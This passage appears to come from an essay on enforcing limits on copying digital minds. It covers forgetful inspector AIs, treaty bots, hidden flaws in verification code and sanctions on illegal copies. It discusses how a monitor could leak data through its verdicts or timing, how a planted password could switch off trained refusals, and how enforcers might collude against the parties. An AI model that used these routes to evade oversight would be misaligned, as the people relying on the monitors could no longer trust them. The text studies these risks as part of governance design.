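Continuously watching a rival's factories and data centres would expose many secrets unrelated to copying. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that digital minds could do some of this monitoring while revealing less. An inspector mind would have full access to private hardware, report whether anyone there was breaking the rules, and then discard its memories of the visit. A treaty bot would enforce an agreement between parties that distrust each other.

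### An inspector that forgets

Shulman described a team of such inspectors in 2010. Each treaty member would send copies of its own minds to work together inside an open-source program that protected them from tampering. Any one of them could raise the alarm alone. Their messages would be short and public so nobody could hide a code in them, and the team would regularly return to an earlier saved state. If five inspectors each had an independent 50% chance of noticing a violation, at least one would notice it 97% of the time. But if each had a 1% chance of raising a false alarm, about 5% of honest sites would face an accusation.

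Simpler versions are possible with present-day AI. In *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference*, Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues (2025) propose using an AI model as a neutral third party. The parties would agree on the model, its instructions, the data each may enter and the answers the model may give. The model would keep no memory between uses. For example, two people who wanted to know which of them was richer would each enter their wealth, and the model could answer only "first" or "second".

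Duddu and He (2026), in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, built a working system of this kind. They found that a language model running on secure chips could still reveal private data in its answers. Training the model to resist leaks and adding a second program to check and reword its answers made the leaks negligible in their tests. But everyone still has to trust the chips' manufacturer, and rivals that make their own chips probably wouldn't.

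An inspector that can answer only yes or no gives away very little. If its makers had secretly programmed it to leak data through its verdicts, one bit per visit, leaking a one-terabyte mind would take eight trillion visits. Leaking a 256-bit encryption key would take only 256, but about half of those verdicts would be accusations, which the host would notice. The inspector could also encode data in how long it waits to answer, so it should always answer at a set time.

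Bostrom and Shulman suggest publishing the inspector's source code so that every party can check it. But a party with the code could run the inspector privately thousands of times until it found a way to hide copies. Shumailov and colleagues warn of a similar weakness in open models. Scher and Thiergart would hide the workings of an AI monitor from the country it monitors, and let that country check only that the monitor can't send out more than its verdict. This would protect the country's secrets, but the country couldn't tell whether the monitor was likely to accuse it unfairly.

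Forgetting also causes problems. An accused party can't ask the inspector for its reasons, and an inspector with no memory of other sites can't notice that a party keeps moving its extra copies to buildings that have already passed. The parties could inspect all of a suspect's sites at once and preserve the data behind an accusation until someone had heard an appeal. Scher and Thiergart suggest that a multinational committee could use computers with no outside connection to review whatever a monitor flags.

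### Two ways to build a treaty bot

Bostrom and Shulman think treaty bots would often need at least human-level intelligence. They expect the bots to be useful for agreements that are hard to write as contracts because they depend on judgement. A copying limit is probably one of these, since someone has to decide what counts as one copy. Bostrom and Shulman are less sure that AI would help parties agree on terms.

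They describe two ways for distrustful parties to get a bot that both can trust:

1. **Joint construction.** The parties build the bot together and make it understandable to both. This fails if either party can't detect subtle flaws that the other has planted.
2. **Design by the less skilled party.** The more skilled party then inspects the bot and accepts it, which reduces the risk of a hidden function that one side can't find. This fails if the less skilled party can't design a bot that is capable enough.

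Another risk of letting the less skilled party design the bot is that the more skilled party might find an honest mistake in the design, say nothing, accept the bot and exploit the mistake later. The designer could offer a reward for reporting flaws, but a reliable way to evade the limit would probably be worth more.

The parties might not need a shared bot if each trained its own minds to refuse to help break the treaty. Scher and Thiergart think this is probably feasible for current AI after a few years of research, but they tentatively put the time needed for more advanced systems at anywhere up to a century. A developer could plant a secret password that switches the refusal off, or remove the refusal with further training. The minds would also have to follow whatever version of the rule was in force, because a copying limit needs tightening as software improves, whereas a ban on making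 biological weapons can stay the same for decades.

### A contest for hidden flaws

The Underhanded C Contest (2015) gives some idea of how well a skilled programmer can hide a flaw. Contestants write code that looks correct but is secretly designed to malfunction. The 2015 task concerned two imaginary countries that had agreed to destroy nuclear warheads. Each wanted proof that the other's warheads were real, but a full scan would reveal their design, so the countries wanted a program that would compare a scan with a reference and output only yes or no.

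Entrants had to write a comparison program that worked correctly in general but accepted a fake under conditions the host country could arrange. They scored more points if the program was short and readable, and if the flaw, once found, could pass for an innocent mistake.

The organiser, Scott Craver, received more than 40 entries, according to *Results of the 2015 Underhanded C Contest* (XcottCraver, 2016). About a third used the same trick, and the judges left most of those entries off their shortlist. Some others worked only if someone altered the computer running the program. Inspection experts told the judges that they couldn't completely rule out such tampering, because of who might have custody of the machines. The winner, Linus Åkesson of Sweden, wrote a program that Craver described as simple and completely innocent-looking, with a flaw that an adversary could trigger under realistic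 conditions.

The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *"Underhanded C" Contest Highlights Challenges For Nuclear Arms Control Verification Technologies* notes that no standards existed at the time for writing or reviewing this kind of code. Inspectors can gain some confidence in hardware by choosing devices at random or taking them apart, but random choice doesn't help if every device runs the same flawed software.

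The judges knew that every entry contained a flaw, so the contest doesn't show how often an ordinary reviewer would miss one. Treaty parties could also spend far longer on the review. But the entrants hid their flaws in short programs for a prize of $1,000. A treaty bot would be much larger, nobody could read it line by line if it were a neural network, and a party might gain a great deal by corrupting it.

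Simple devices are easier to trust. *Disarmament Hacking 2.0* (2021) describes a warhead checker that Kütt, Göttsche and Gläser built from about $700 worth of parts. It compares an object's gamma rays with a reference and lights a lamp to show whether they match. In 100 one-minute tests, half with a genuine sample and half with a slightly altered one, the device reliably distinguished the two. But the designs of two of its components were not fully public, and the developers of earlier checkers had not agreed on a common approach.

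Kütt had already written about a similar problem at Volkswagen, whose cars ran software that cheated on emissions tests. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2015) summarizes his argument that arms control relies on similarly complex, proprietary equipment that outsiders struggle to examine. Parties to a copying limit should therefore probably use the simplest device that can do each job. For example, a sensor that measures a chip's power use requires much less trust than a mind that judges what the chip is computing.

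### When an enforcer becomes a central authority

If a treaty bot only reports violations, the parties still decide whether to punish them, but a bot with weapons or control over everyone's chips could act without the parties. In *Robin Hanson on Carl Shulman's recent paper*, a LessWrong discussion, one participant argued that a commission able to overcome any local challenge to its authority would be a singleton, and another agreed. Shulman writes that scaling up his inspection teams could produce a singleton.

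An enforcer can be stronger than any one party but weaker than all of them together. Suppose ten parties have a strength of 100 each and the enforcer has 200. It can overpower a single violator, but if it tried to rule, the ten could stop it with a combined strength of 1,000. Even if three parties took its side, the other seven would have 700 against 500. This depends on the parties being roughly equal. If one party had a strength of 600 and the rest had 400 between them, an enforcer strong enough to stop the largest party would also be stronger than all the others combined, so they could restrain the enforcer only with the largest party's help.

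The parties could also divide the powers. One system might detect violations and another judge them, while the parties kept control of the switches that cut off a violator's chips. Or they could build five enforcers and require any three to agree before acting. If each has an independent 10% chance of a serious hidden flaw, the chance that three or more are flawed is under 1%. This works only if separate teams design them. Five copies of one design would share its flaws, so the chance would still be 10%.

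Several enforcers might still collude against the parties. Bostrom and Shulman warn that better coordination technology could help companies form cartels. The same technology could help enforcers collude. Bostrom and Shulman want several groups in society to share control over any autonomous AI security force, with active measures against coups.

Someone must also be able to change the enforcers' instructions. Bostrom and Shulman expect that exact copies of committed minds could enforce a treaty permanently, and the same technique would work equally well for protecting minority rights or maintaining a tyranny. A treaty bot that nobody could amend would keep enforcing a copying limit after the limit stopped making sense, while one that a single party could amend would let that party rule the others. Letting any seven of ten parties change the bot or switch it off would keep final authority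 with the parties, provided the bot was too weak to resist them.

### A limit on the enforcer's own copies

An enforcer may need many copies of itself. Shulman imagines that a state could have as many monitors as other residents. In the earlier example, the world's leading AI chips could run at most 842,000 copies, which would leave room for 421,000 other residents. The enforcer's copies therefore have to count towards the limit, because exempting them could create the largest exception to it.

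The enforcer wouldn't always have to match a violator copy for copy. Cutting the power to a data centre takes about the same effort whether it runs a hundred minds or ten thousand, but reading those minds or resisting a cyberattack by them might take many more inspectors. The parties could allow the enforcer a small fixed share of the world's compute, perhaps 1%, and keep a sealed reserve of chips for emergencies. If a violator started with ten illegal copies and doubled them every day, it would have 10,240 after ten days. Matching them one for one would use up a reserve large enough for 10,000 enforcers by about then, so the enforcers would need to stop the violator sooner.

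Four rules could help keep the reserve from becoming an army:

- Several parties hold separate keys to the reserve, and most of them must agree to open it.
- Each emergency copy stops on a set date unless the parties renew it.
- The chips stay in many territories, so no single party controls the power supply.
- Chips seized from a violator go to the parties or stay switched off, so that the enforcer can't grow by making arrests.

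The parties could check an enforcer's compliance with these rules more easily than one another's, because an enforcer needs no trade secrets or military plans of its own. They could insist on seeing every chip it used and every program it loaded, as long as the data from its inspections stayed hidden.

### Illegal copies that did nothing wrong

Seizing illegally caught fish takes away the poacher's profit without harming an innocent person, but seizing an illegal copy of a mind could harm one, because the copy may be a person who had no say in being made. If a firm started the copy from a stolen file, the copy is a victim, and Bostrom and Shulman compare this kind of piracy to kidnapping and human trafficking. A copy of a mind that chose to copy itself is harder to judge, because it remembers making that choice. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that closely related copies might share responsibility,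 much as people remain responsible for what they did when they were younger.

The possible sanctions differ both in how well they deter and in whom they hurt:

| Sanction | Deterrence | Justice |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the illegal copies | Weak if the violator can restart them | May kill innocent people |
| Suspend them | Weak if the violator expects them back | Reversible, but the copies lose time |
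| Take compute from the violator | Strong, even against clans | Can slow or stop its legal copies too |
| Reduce the copies' political weight | Strong only if the aim was votes | Gives innocent copies a lower standing |
| Penalize the maker | Strong if the maker can't escape | Falls on whoever made the decision |

*Till I can get my satisfaction* (2025), which discusses the public's desire to punish AI, equates deletion with capital punishment but notes that people may not see it as harmful. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) asks what would count as death for a being that can branch into several copies and return from a stored state. If the original is still running, deleting a copy after one minute destroys a minute of separate experience, while deleting it after a year destroys a year of memories and friendships. Deletion therefore becomes harder to justify the longer enforcers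 take to find the copy.

Suspension avoids most of this harm. Bostrom and Shulman recommend storing the most advanced current AIs when they stop running, and think it may be reasonable to spend about 0.1% as much on storage as is budgeted for running them. Enforcers could likewise store illegal copies and restart them when the limit allowed. Each restarted copy should count against its maker's quota, or violators would gain places in the queue by cheating. The parties would also have to guard the store, because whoever captured it would have a large workforce ready to run.

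Under a compute cap, the enforcers might not need to shut down any copies. Suppose a party may run 1,000 copies and has made 200 more. If all 1,200 share the permitted compute, each runs at 83% of normal speed, and the party has gained almost no extra labour. Taking away 10% of its compute as a penalty would reduce the speed to 75%. Nobody would die, though the original copies would lose some speed because of a decision they may not have made.

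Slowing the copies down wouldn't remove their votes. Bostrom and Shulman suggest limiting the political power of copies made by illegal mass replication, to reduce the incentive to make them. This is hard to reconcile with their own principle that minds don't differ in moral status merely because they came into existence differently. They answer that strong practical reasons can justify treating minds of equal moral status unequally. Their other proposal, that a mind and its copies share one vote, seems fairer because it would also apply to legal copies.

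Penalties on the maker are the fairest option, but a maker that can copy itself may be hard to punish. *Human Indignity* (2018) describes how an AI that controlled a legal entity could set up another in a different country, sometimes within an hour and for $70, and then dissolve the original. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) discusses a punishment that needs no state, modelled on medieval outlawry. A violator would lose its registration, and other agents would have to refuse it service or risk sanctions themselves. If a punished operator could still create new agents, it could use them to return to business, so the ban would have to cover any new copies it controlled.

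### Minds that do not fear punishment

Some writers doubt that threats would work on AIs. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) says it is unclear whether punishing an AI is feasible, and Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, doubts that conventional enforcement will suit agents that act at unprecedented speed and scale. *How to Count AIs* (2026) argues that an agent needs only goals for penalties to work on it, even though AIs may not feel the fear and pain through which penalties work on humans. If losing its chips would stop an AI from reaching its goal, it has a reason to avoid losing them.

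Deletion may not deter a clan's copies, even where losing chips would. Suppose a mind can gain 10 by breaking the limit, with a 50% chance that enforcers catch it and delete it. If it values its own survival at 100, its expected loss is 50, so it obeys. A mind that cares only about its clan would count its deletion as a loss of only the resources needed to start a replacement, say 1, so it would break the limit even if enforcers caught it every time. If enforcers also took chips worth 30 to the clan, its expected loss at a 50% chance of being caught would be about 15, and it would obey.

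Bostrom and Shulman therefore suggest aiming sanctions at the group's goals or at whoever created such minds. They also warn that a group spread over several countries may survive anything one country does to it. The countries would have to act together, or the group could move its work to one that had not joined in.

Willingness to die could also help enforcers. Ordinary accusers may keep quiet for fear of retaliation, but a violator couldn't easily intimidate inspectors who didn't mind being deleted.

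### A right to reproduce

The Universal Declaration of Human Rights includes a right "to found a family". Bostrom and Shulman hold that two beings with the same abilities and conscious experience have the same moral status, whether they run on neurons or chips. A digital mind like a human in these ways would therefore seem to have a similar claim to reproduce. An emulation of someone who wanted children would probably still want descendants, and a copying limit would deny it something people care about deeply.

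Bostrom and Shulman argue that some rights, including freedom of reproduction, need adapting for AIs with superhuman abilities in the relevant area, much as campaign finance laws may restrict the speech of billionaires and corporations. They also argue that because digital minds are so easy to copy, they may need different rules from otherwise equivalent biological minds.

The new minds also have interests. Bostrom and Shulman worry that one unusually compliant individual could copy itself so many times that the copies form an enormous exploited underclass, whose members all appear to consent. A limit on copying could protect those copies from the original's choice to make them.

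Makers could avoid part of the conflict by building minds that don't want to reproduce. Bostrom and Shulman think giving AIs particular motivations is not generally wrong, and they prefer new minds whose wishes don't clash strongly with everyone else's. But this approach wouldn't work for emulations, which would inherit human wishes, and a violator could still build minds eager to copy themselves.

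The comparison with campaign finance suggests allowing each mind a limited amount of reproduction. But unlike a billionaire's advertisement, a copy would presumably have the same right to reproduce as its maker. If every mind may make one copy every thirty years and none dies, the population doubles every thirty years. A mind that runs a thousand times faster than a human experiences thirty years in eleven days. If the treaty measured experienced time, one such mind could become more than eight billion within a year. Measuring calendar time would prevent this, but the mind would experience 30,000 years between copies.
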